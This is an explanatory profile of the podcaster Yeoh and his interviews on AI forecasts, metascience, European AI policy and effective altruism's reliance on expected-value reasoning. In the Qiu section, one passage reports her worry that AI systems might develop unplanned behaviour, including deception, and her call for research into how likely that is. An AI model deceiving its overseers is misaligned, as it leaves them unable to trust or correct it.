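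Aschenbrenner's other great worry was falling birth rates, because fewer people would mean fewer researchers and eventually no growth. Yeoh proposed a carbon tax with all the proceeds going to people who have children. He thought the tax would appeal to the left and the prospect of more births to the right. Aschenbrenner called the idea neat but doubted that money could reverse such a large change in values.

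Aschenbrenner thought a language model of roughly human ability could plausibly arrive within five to ten years. He expected it to matter about as much as the internet and to be "much less transformative than people think". He dismissed talk of 20 per cent annual growth as one of people's "crazy ideas", but he stressed his uncertainty and still ranked AI among the top things to worry about.

Three years later, after working at OpenAI, he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that AI could be doing the work of AI researchers by 2027, that systems far beyond human ability could soon follow, and that economic growth of 30 per cent a year or more was possible. His forecast of when capable language models would arrive was good, but he gave up his modest view of their consequences. Yeoh now lists the interview first among his recommendations for new listeners and notes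 that it came before the essays.

### Kanjun Qiu on why funders resemble each other

In January 2023 Yeoh interviewed Kanjun Qiu, who co-founded and ran the AI company Generally Intelligent. Much of the episode, *Kanjun Qiu* (2023), concerns metascience, the study of how science is funded, organised and judged. Qiu had written a long essay on the subject with Nielsen.

Qiu and Nielsen had started from the puzzle of why new funders often promise to back risky research and then pay for the same cautious work as everyone else. They suspected that the usual ways of organizing science were only a small sample of what could work. Qiu said that aliens who did science would probably know about mathematics and atoms, but that there is no reason to expect them to have PhDs or tenure.

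One of their ideas is to fund only the projects on which reviewers disagree. Suppose three reviewers score one project 6, 6 and 6 out of ten and another 10, 7 and 1. Both average 6, but an ordinary panel may well prefer the first, safer project, while a "high-variance" funder would choose the second. Another idea is for science funders to list the great projects they turned down, as the investment firm Bessemer does with companies. This would force them to notice their own excessive caution.

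Qiu called the resistance to such schemes "institutional antibodies". She said established institutions react badly to newcomers that threaten them, and recalled Harvard doing so when the Thiel Fellowship began paying young people to skip university. Yeoh wondered if this was just culture that had become rigid with age. Qiu thought competition mattered too, and that the young companies around her coped because old firms go out of business and antitrust law restrains the large ones.

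She also blamed insecurity. A manager who spends someone else's money has to show results, whereas a donor who controls the money can risk looking foolish. Her example was the Arnold Foundation, which backed the founder of the Center for Open Science after other funders had rejected him for years. It is a good example, but a single success is weak evidence of how well donors who answer to nobody do overall, since they are equally free to persist with a bad idea.

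Yeoh was more protective of old institutions. He argued that their knowledge is closer to art than to physics, because its value depends on the people, place and period. Even a randomised trial of a university or fellowship might mislead, since its results would change as society did.

Controlled trials are a favourite subject of Yeoh's. He asked Aschenbrenner, and later Qiu, why they never became established in the ancient world, since they need no special equipment. Qiu suggested that without statistics the Greeks and Romans could not have told a small effect from chance. Yeoh was not quite convinced, because geometry seemed harder to him than the statistics behind a simple trial.

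Yeoh asked more cautiously about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He said some people devote their careers to it while others are unconcerned, and asked whether it was "a small but real risk" or overstated. Qiu answered that "none of us really know how these models are going to evolve". She said a complex system can develop behaviour that nobody planned, possibly including deception, and she wanted researchers to study how likely that is. She hoped engineers would come to understand neural networks as they understand bridges, which are safe enough because people know how they work.

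### Alex Petropoulos on Europe and AI

The October 2026 episode is about what governments should do if AI moves faster than they can. Alex Petropoulos is chief of staff at the Arq Foundation, which works on preparing Europe for AI, and co-wrote *Europe 2031*, a story in which Europe prepares badly. In Then Do Better's *Alex Petropoulos*, he describes fiction as "dark magic" that frightens people a policy paper would never reach, so he thinks a writer should be right before using it. The story's intended readers were the two or three thousand most important people in a country.

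In the story, everyone does what seems sensible within their own institution, and Europe fails anyway. Petropoulos said that if AI turns out to be a fairly normal technology, Europe can follow the progress studies programme of deregulation and reform and will probably be fine. But those reforms take five to ten years to work. If AI advances faster than that, or the United States treats it as a security asset and restricts access, Europe needs something to bargain with in the meantime, and he suggested its factories and industrial data.

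Yeoh pressed Petropoulos on whether Europe could simply get very good at using American AI. Petropoulos replied that Europe will have to import American systems whatever happens, so it should focus on keeping some influence over the supply. Yeoh thought Europe might need less consensus, and even "a tiny bit less democracy", to defend democracy. He did not say which decisions should be made without a vote, so it is hard to tell whether he meant faster planning permission or something more serious.

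Petropoulos had changed his mind about a publicly funded European laboratory to rival the leading AI companies. He cited an estimate of €780 billion to train a competitive model. Even if governments found the money, they would need a way to pay for later models, which private companies fund from their sales.

Yeoh returned to the puzzle he had discussed with Qiu when he talked about research funding. He said that a funder's claim to take high risks is false if two thirds of its projects succeed. By the standards of drug development and venture capital, no more than one in ten should work. He would therefore be content if every project failed at ARIA, the British agency for ambitious research. Looking at success rates is a useful check on funders' boasts, but being content with complete failure goes too far, because the result would look the same whether the funder took bold risks or chose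 badly.

Both men were excited about science. Petropoulos, who studied mathematics, pointed to AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and expected the fastest progress wherever a computer can check the answer. Yeoh, drawing on his knowledge of medicine, saw no way for AI to avoid human drug trials, which take eight to ten years on average. He thought cutting that to six or eight years should be easy, but he would like to see it cut to one or two.

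### Yeoh's own view of AI risk

Yeoh asks about AI risk more often than he gives an opinion, and his remarks over five years are mostly improvised. In 2021 he told Aschenbrenner that the internet had probably not raised the risk of extinction, and suggested that AI might not either.

By 2023 he sounded less relaxed. He knew enough biology to appreciate AI's success in predicting how proteins fold, which he called the equivalent of magic. He expected the consequences to be "both very exciting and scary at the same time". In the same conversation he said of longtermists that "they overrate existential risks, but that's probably because everyone else underrates existential risks", and guessed that the truth lay somewhere in the middle. This is a comment on the two groups more than an estimate of the risk, since the middle could be anywhere between a 10 per cent chance of extinction and almost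 none.

Yeoh distinguished two dangers in his conversation with Petropoulos. The first is an intelligence so far above ours that people matter to it no more than mice matter to us. Yeoh said this seems "quite sci-fi to a lot of people that I know", though he didn't quite say that it seems so to him. The second is that AI gives malicious people much greater power at much lower cost, which he thought almost everyone finds plausible.

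He was still "pretty optimistic" about misuse. He argued that terrifying capabilities have existed for years, and that evil people have done far less with them than they could have. He attributed this to a complicated set of reasons that should still hold, but did not list them. If one of them is that mass killing takes rare skills, AI may weaken that barrier, which is the danger he had just described.

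He was doubtful about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. He said a little of it was probably happening, but put it at perhaps 5 per cent and certainly below 50. He did not say whether he meant the chance of a runaway process or the share of progress that AI already contributes.

Yeoh's main reason for hope is progress on climate change. He said the middle forecast ten or twenty years ago was for about four degrees of warming, and now it is between two and three. People acted, if slowly, and made many of the worst outcomes less likely. This left him "cautiously optimistic" about other complicated problems, though he added that "there's not exact analogy because of the tail risk in AI", meaning its small chance of an extreme disaster.

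The caveat matters more than he suggested. Governments and companies had decades to bring the climate forecast down, and could track temperatures and the price of solar panels while they did so. Even so, extreme warming remains possible. Aschenbrenner had reminded Yeoh in 2021 that scientists still did not know precisely how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, so a path now expected to lead to less than three degrees of warming could turn out hotter. He took some comfort from carbon capture, which could serve as expensive insurance if warming was severe, but saw nothing similar for nuclear war.

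## Yeoh's argument with effective altruism

Yeoh gives away a tenth of his income, has attended an effective altruism conference and posts on the movement's main online forum, but he does not call himself an effective altruist. In November 2022 he wrote on the forum that he was probably "more pluralist than the median EA". Pluralists think that several things, such as welfare, fairness and beauty, matter in their own right and cannot be reduced to a single total.

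Yeoh thinks the name "effective altruism" covers at least three groups: followers of the philosopher Peter Singer, who want to reduce suffering wherever it occurs; longtermists; and people who simply want to think harder about how to do good. He sounds closest to the last group, and he objects to the arithmetic that the other two often rely on.

### Forum posts, a prize entry and microgrants

Yeoh published 20 posts on the EA Forum between April 2022 and August 2024, 15 of them in 2022. Most advertise something, such as a podcast episode, an unconference or a prize. In one, he offered a bounty for working out the most effective way to travel between London and Barcelona. When someone gave an answer based on working time during the journey, Yeoh asked for the carbon emissions too.

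In August 2022 Yeoh entered a contest for new causes run by Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism. His entry proposed wider use of advance market commitments, in which funders promise to buy a product at a set price before it exists. Suppose a vaccine costs £200 million to develop and £2 a dose to make, and poor countries can pay £3 a dose. Selling 100 million doses would earn a company only £100 million above production costs, which is less than it spent on development, so it never starts. If donors promise to add £2 a dose, the same sales earn £300 million, enough to cover development and leave a profit. If nobody produces a working vaccine, the donors pay nothing.

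Yeoh applied the idea to low-carbon chemicals, where no manufacturer wants to pay for cleaner plant without guaranteed customers. He supposed that $10 million could set up an organisation to gather the guarantees, saving 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth $50 billion at $100 a tonne. He called this a return of about 500 times, but his figures give 5,000, well above the 1,000 he understood Open Philanthropy to want. However, the $10 million excludes what the buyers would pay. Yeoh doubted that a suitable leader would come forward, and he concluded that none of his ideas met the threshold. According to *Cause Exploration Prizes*, Open Philanthropy offered $200 to everyone who entered in good faith.

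Yeoh's own grants are much smaller. He pays up to £1,000, mostly out of his earnings as a pension fund manager, to people when the money might change the course of their project or life. He advertised the grants on the forum on 11 November 2022, the day the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and Yeoh expected money for such projects to become scarcer. One recent grant had gone to Bryan Kam, who was developing better methods of philosophical inquiry. Both artists and effective altruists can apply, so Yeoh has to choose between projects whose success can't be measured in the same way.

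### Art and expected value

In January 2023 Qiu asked Yeoh why people in Silicon Valley and effective altruism seemed to care so little about art. Yeoh blamed a utilitarian tradition, which he traced from Jeremy Bentham to Singer and Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Reasons and Persons*. People in this tradition compare options by expected value, so they need a number for every outcome. They can find one for malaria nets, but Yeoh said that art is hard and perhaps impossible to measure, and that its worth changes with the period, the people and the culture. Anyone who relies on the calculation therefore leaves art out, or adjusts the numbers until the answer looks more human, which he called a "fudge". Yet he thinks art has mattered at turning points in history, because it changes what people believe about one another.

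Yeoh's main example was a white Texan who took up minority rights after hearing Louis Armstrong play and recognising genius in a black man. Yeoh described him as a lawyer for Martin Luther King, but almost certainly meant Charles L. Black Jr., a constitutional scholar who was not King's lawyer. Black was 16 when he heard Armstrong in Austin in 1931. He helped write the brief against segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1954. He later traced his path to that case back to the concert, so the corrected story supports Yeoh's argument at least as well.

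The Armstrong concert is a single example, chosen because of what followed. Armstrong played to many white southerners who did not become civil rights lawyers, and art has also moved people in worse directions. The film *The Birth of a Nation* helped revive the Ku Klux Klan in 1915. Yeoh's prize entry mentioned a claim that an art film had stirred American evangelicals over abortion, which readers will see as progress or harm depending on their politics.

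In principle, expected value can also be calculated for art. Suppose a concert costs £1,000 and has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off a change worth £10 billion. Its expected value is £10,000, ten times the cost. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected value falls to £10. Nobody knows which chance is closer to the truth. Yeoh made a similar estimate in the prize entry, where he imagined Paul McCartney promoting restaurants that serve meat grown from cells. If 2 million followers each told ten friends, and 1 per cent of those friends changed their diet, that would be 200,000 people, though the 1 per cent is a guess.

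Qiu largely agreed with Yeoh. She used to think that a better formula could capture what was missing, but she now runs a research lab, where she can measure very little. She also pointed out that Singer explicitly ranks funding the arts below saving lives abroad. This is awkward for Yeoh's account, because it shows that Singer considered art rather than overlooking it. People often make such comparisons without a common unit of measurement, as the Gate Theatre did when it chose *Nakamitsu* for its award and as Yeoh does with grant applications.

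### The 51/49 bet

Yeoh described a bet to Qiu to show where maximising expected value goes wrong. The player has a 51 per cent chance of doubling the value of the world and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone who maximises expected value will play, and keep playing for the same reason. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or about 1.22 times the starting value, but the chance that the world survives is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. The expected value rises only because the world, if it survives, is worth 1,024 times as much as at the start.

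In a review that Then Do Better reprints, Cowen wrote that Bankman-Fried seemed to want to play this bet with the world's population. FTX had been bankrupt for two months when Yeoh raised the bet with Qiu.

Yeoh mentioned the St Petersburg paradox alongside the bet, but the two pose different problems. In the St Petersburg game, a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads, and pays £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third and so on. Each possibility adds £1 to the expected value (½ × £2, ¼ × £4 …), so the total is infinite, although half of all players win £2. The player risks only the entry fee, and the paradox comes from enormous prizes that almost nobody wins. If the casino can pay out only £1 billion, the game is worth about £30 and the paradox largely disappears. Limiting the prize does not fix Yeoh's bet, where the danger begins with the first, fairly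 modest doubling.

Economists can refuse both by maximising expected utility instead of expected value, which is their standard approach. Utility can rise more slowly than wealth, as it does for most people. If the present world has a utility of 1 and a destroyed one 0, the bet is worth taking only if a doubled world has a utility above 1/0.51, or about 1.96. Someone who puts it at 1.9 should decline, since 0.51 × 1.9 is about 0.97. Yeoh regards utility as part of the fudge, but Daniel Bernoulli had a good independent reason for proposing the idea in 1738, which was that an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one.

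The bet is a problem for the narrower group of utilitarians who think that every additional happy life adds the same amount of good. They cannot say that the second world is worth less than the first, so they have to take the bet, stop counting lives equally, or stop maximising expected value.

### Asteroids and tiny probabilities

Yeoh took much of his case from Larry Temkin, a moral philosopher then at Rutgers University who had been Parfit's first doctoral student. Yeoh and Temkin talked for three hours in July 2022. Yeoh then posted a long passage on the forum in which Temkin describes a hypothetical choice between two projects.

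The first option is certain to rescue 100 million people, who would otherwise die at 15 after miserable lives and will instead live well to 75. Temkin scores this at 825 billion units of welfare. The second option is an asteroid deflector with a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, against an asteroid with a 1 in 250,000 chance of wiping out humanity in the next 200 years. The combined chance that the deflector saves everyone is 4 in a billion. But Temkin supposes that survival would very probably lead to 100 billion people living splendidly for 500 million years, so he scores the deflector at 36,000 billion, over 43 times as much as rescuing the poor. By the same reasoning, a backup for the deflector and a backup for that backup would each also score higher than helping the poor.

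Temkin accepts the mathematics and thinks expected utility is a useful tool, but he would help the poor rather than fund the deflector. Nick Beckstead, a prominent effective altruist whose thesis Temkin had supervised, told him that the deflector might be among the least effective ways to reduce existential risk, and that other projects could be thousands or millions of times better. Temkin thought this only postponed the difficulty, because once funders had paid for the better projects, they would still have to choose the deflector over the poor.

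Effective altruists also worry about chasing tiny chances of huge rewards. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, which defends longtermism, describes such worries as common for over a decade in the debate on "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises a reward so vast that handing it over has a high expected value, however little you believe him. The essay bases its case on larger probabilities, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 existential risk this century. That is a fair answer to the concern only if estimates like Ord's are roughly right and people can reduce the risk.

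### Premature babies and diabetes

Yeoh's healthcare example is closer to real decisions. He told Qiu that it costs $500,000 to $1 million or more to save a premature baby, and $20,000 to $30,000 to save someone with diabetes. The money for one baby would save roughly 17 to 50 people with diabetes, so by a simple calculation, it should always go to them. But Yeoh says that when researchers ask the public, most people want to save some of the babies.

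The example depends on whether the prices are for a life or for a year of life. Yeoh gave Qiu a price per life, but in other conversations he has used almost the same diabetes figure for a single healthy year. A baby who costs $1 million to save and lives to 80 costs $12,500 per year of life. If the diabetes treatment costs $20,000 for one year, saving the baby is cheaper per year, and the calculation matches the public's preference. The two conflict if, as Yeoh told Temkin, care for premature babies usually costs the National Health Service much more than £30,000 per year of life gained, which is roughly its limit for most treatments.

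Even then, the public's answer is limited evidence. It suggests that people don't want a health service to buy as many years of life as it can regardless of fairness. An official can't work out from it how many babies to save, and respondents may not be picturing the patients who would go without. It also doesn't rule out using numbers to make these decisions, since a health service could give extra weight to patients who have no other treatment.

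In the transcript on Then Do Better, Temkin objected to the choice itself, asking why the baby should compete with other patients when rich societies spend a billion dollars on a sports arena. He also described VillageReach, a charity that brings healthcare to remote African communities. Spending the same money on a doctor in a city slum could save far more people, but a child in a distant village would then have a worse chance in life because of where she was born. Temkin considers both efficiency and fairness important.

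Disabled people have a further reason to distrust these measures. Suppose a health economist scores a year with a certain disability at 0.7 of a healthy year. Ten extra years for someone with that disability then count as seven, so saving that person looks like worse value. Yeoh wrote on the forum that many disabled people reject such scores, and that Singer's views on disability "taint" effective altruism for Yeoh's friends in that community. Singer has argued that parents should be able to choose to end the life of a severely disabled newborn. Yeoh acknowledged that people might be misreading Singer, and advised effective altruists who disagree with Singer to say so.

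### Temkin's case against transitivity

Yeoh's most ambitious claim is that expected utility theory rests on a false assumption, that "better than" is transitive. "Taller than" is transitive because if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, A must be taller than C. If "better than" does not work this way, nobody can score every option and pick the highest, because scores can always be ranked from lowest to highest.

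Temkin asks his audiences to imagine a very long life, their own or a loved one's, with 15 mosquito bites a month. He then asks whether they would rather it also included two years of the worst torture imaginable or four years of very slightly less intense pain. Nearly everyone chooses the two years. They also prefer four years to eight years of slightly milder pain, eight to sixteen, and so on, until the pain is no worse than one additional mosquito bite a month. If "better than" is transitive, two years of torture must be better than a sixteenth monthly bite, but hardly anyone believes that.

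Temkin thinks all these judgements are correct. When two pains are similar, people weigh intensity against duration and add them up. When one is torture and the other trivial, they don't add them up, because small pains spread over a lifetime never combine. He compares them to straws that blow off a camel's back before the next one lands. He sees no reason to expect a single consistent order if different considerations decide different comparisons.

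Critics can resist the argument in at least two ways. First, doubling two years thirty times gives about 2 billion years, and people may have no reliable sense of what such a long pain would be like. With fewer steps, each drop in intensity would have to be larger, and the shorter pain would no longer be the obvious choice every time. Second, a critic can say that at some step pain stops being unbearable, which makes the longer, milder pain better, and that people miss this step because the boundary is vague.

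People with circular preferences also seem open to exploitation. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay £1 to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to get C back. In *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism*, Yeoh (2025) replies that sensible decision rules can prevent this. They can, but the rules would then determine the choice, which the ranking was supposed to do.

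### How many philosophers agree with Temkin?

Yeoh told Qiu that a majority of thinkers now accept Temkin's view. Temkin had made a weaker claim to Yeoh six months earlier, describing openness to the view rather than belief in it. He said that graduate students in the best departments are now prepared to accept that "better than" might not be transitive, and that some economists agree. When he first suggested the idea in 1977, Parfit and two other eminent philosophers, Thomas Nagel and T. M. Scanlon, rejected it.

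Yeoh's later estimate contradicts him. In the 2025 essay, which he wrote partly with ChatGPT's help, he guesses that about 20 per cent of philosophers accept some real intransitivity and that 20 to 30 per cent firmly reject it. He puts the remaining half in a middle group who doubt that one option must always be better than, worse than or equal to another, a doubt that is compatible with transitivity. Yeoh places John Broome of Oxford in this group, yet Broome once told Temkin that intransitivity was logically impossible. On these figures, most philosophers may well reject Temkin's conclusion.

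Yeoh says the percentages are rough guesses and that he is not an academic philosopher. But he also conflates the share of people who agree with Temkin (20 per cent) with the chance that Temkin is right.

Cowen is persuaded by much of Temkin's work and accepts that many options have no correct ranking, but he does not conclude that they rank in a circle. This seems the safer view. Temkin argues that an option's value can depend on the alternatives to it, which would make circular rankings possible but would not prove that any exist. Gaps in the ranking could explain the same puzzles and disrupt ordinary reasoning less.

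### Ruth Chang and the value of art

Gaps in a ranking also suit Yeoh's argument about art better than circular rankings do. In a 2024 episode of Then Do Better, he interviewed Ruth Chang, professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, about hard choices. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. If a career in law and one in theatre were equal, an extra £100 a year for the lawyer would make law the better choice. It usually doesn't, although the person choosing can still compare the two careers sensibly.

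Yeoh applies the idea of parity to a choice between ending global poverty and a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing human extinction. If the two are on a par, a person can reasonably commit to either, however many future lives the second might save. The same would apply to art and welfare. A donor could choose a theatre over malaria nets without making a mistake, but an effective altruist could equally choose the nets.

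Yeoh would like longtermists to found an art institute that preserves old work and commissions new work meant to last for millennia. He points out that cave paintings and chalk figures on English hillsides have outlasted every government of their time. But most art from those periods has vanished, so these examples are weak evidence that art lasts. His better argument is that a future without art would be less worth saving.

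### Pricing lives with Deena Mousa

Yeoh returned to the baby and the diabetic with Deena Mousa, who has to make such choices as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *Deena Mousa*, Yeoh (2026) asked her how to value a life, and she described two kinds of evidence. Researchers can ask people what they would pay for better health, or they can look at what people do. For example, if workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death for another $1,000 a year, they value a statistical life at $10 million. Neither method is very reliable, because people misjudge risks and don't always know what they would do. Coefficient Giving uses the results to compare gains in health with gains in income, and Mousa warned that its figures mean little outside the institution.

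Pain is even harder to quantify. Funders often measure ill health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. Mousa cited a Japanese study in which people would pay more to avoid the same increase in pain when the illness was more serious. If so, equal numbers of DALYs do not always matter equally. When a figure for one disease looks odd, her team compares it with the figures for others. She called the numbers "a good heuristic", not the final answer.

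Yeoh then asked whether to fund the diabetic or the baby. Mousa would not choose for a government. She said a philanthropic fund like hers tries to do as much good as possible with its money, while an elected government owes its citizens a say in what matters. This answers Yeoh's example better than adjusting the calculations would, because it explains why the public's preference for the babies could bind a health minister but leave a private donor free to keep relying on those calculations.

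Yeoh and Mousa had similar views of the movement itself. Mousa described herself as less of a hard-line utilitarian than Bankman-Fried, and Yeoh called effective philanthropy "definitely underrated", though he was less sure about charitable giving in general. In 2022 he had tentatively suggested that effective altruists put more money into governance, institutions and direct gifts to poor people. Looking back on FTX with Mousa, he called the affair a win for "normal boring covenants" and said he now understood why organisations have ordinary independent boards.
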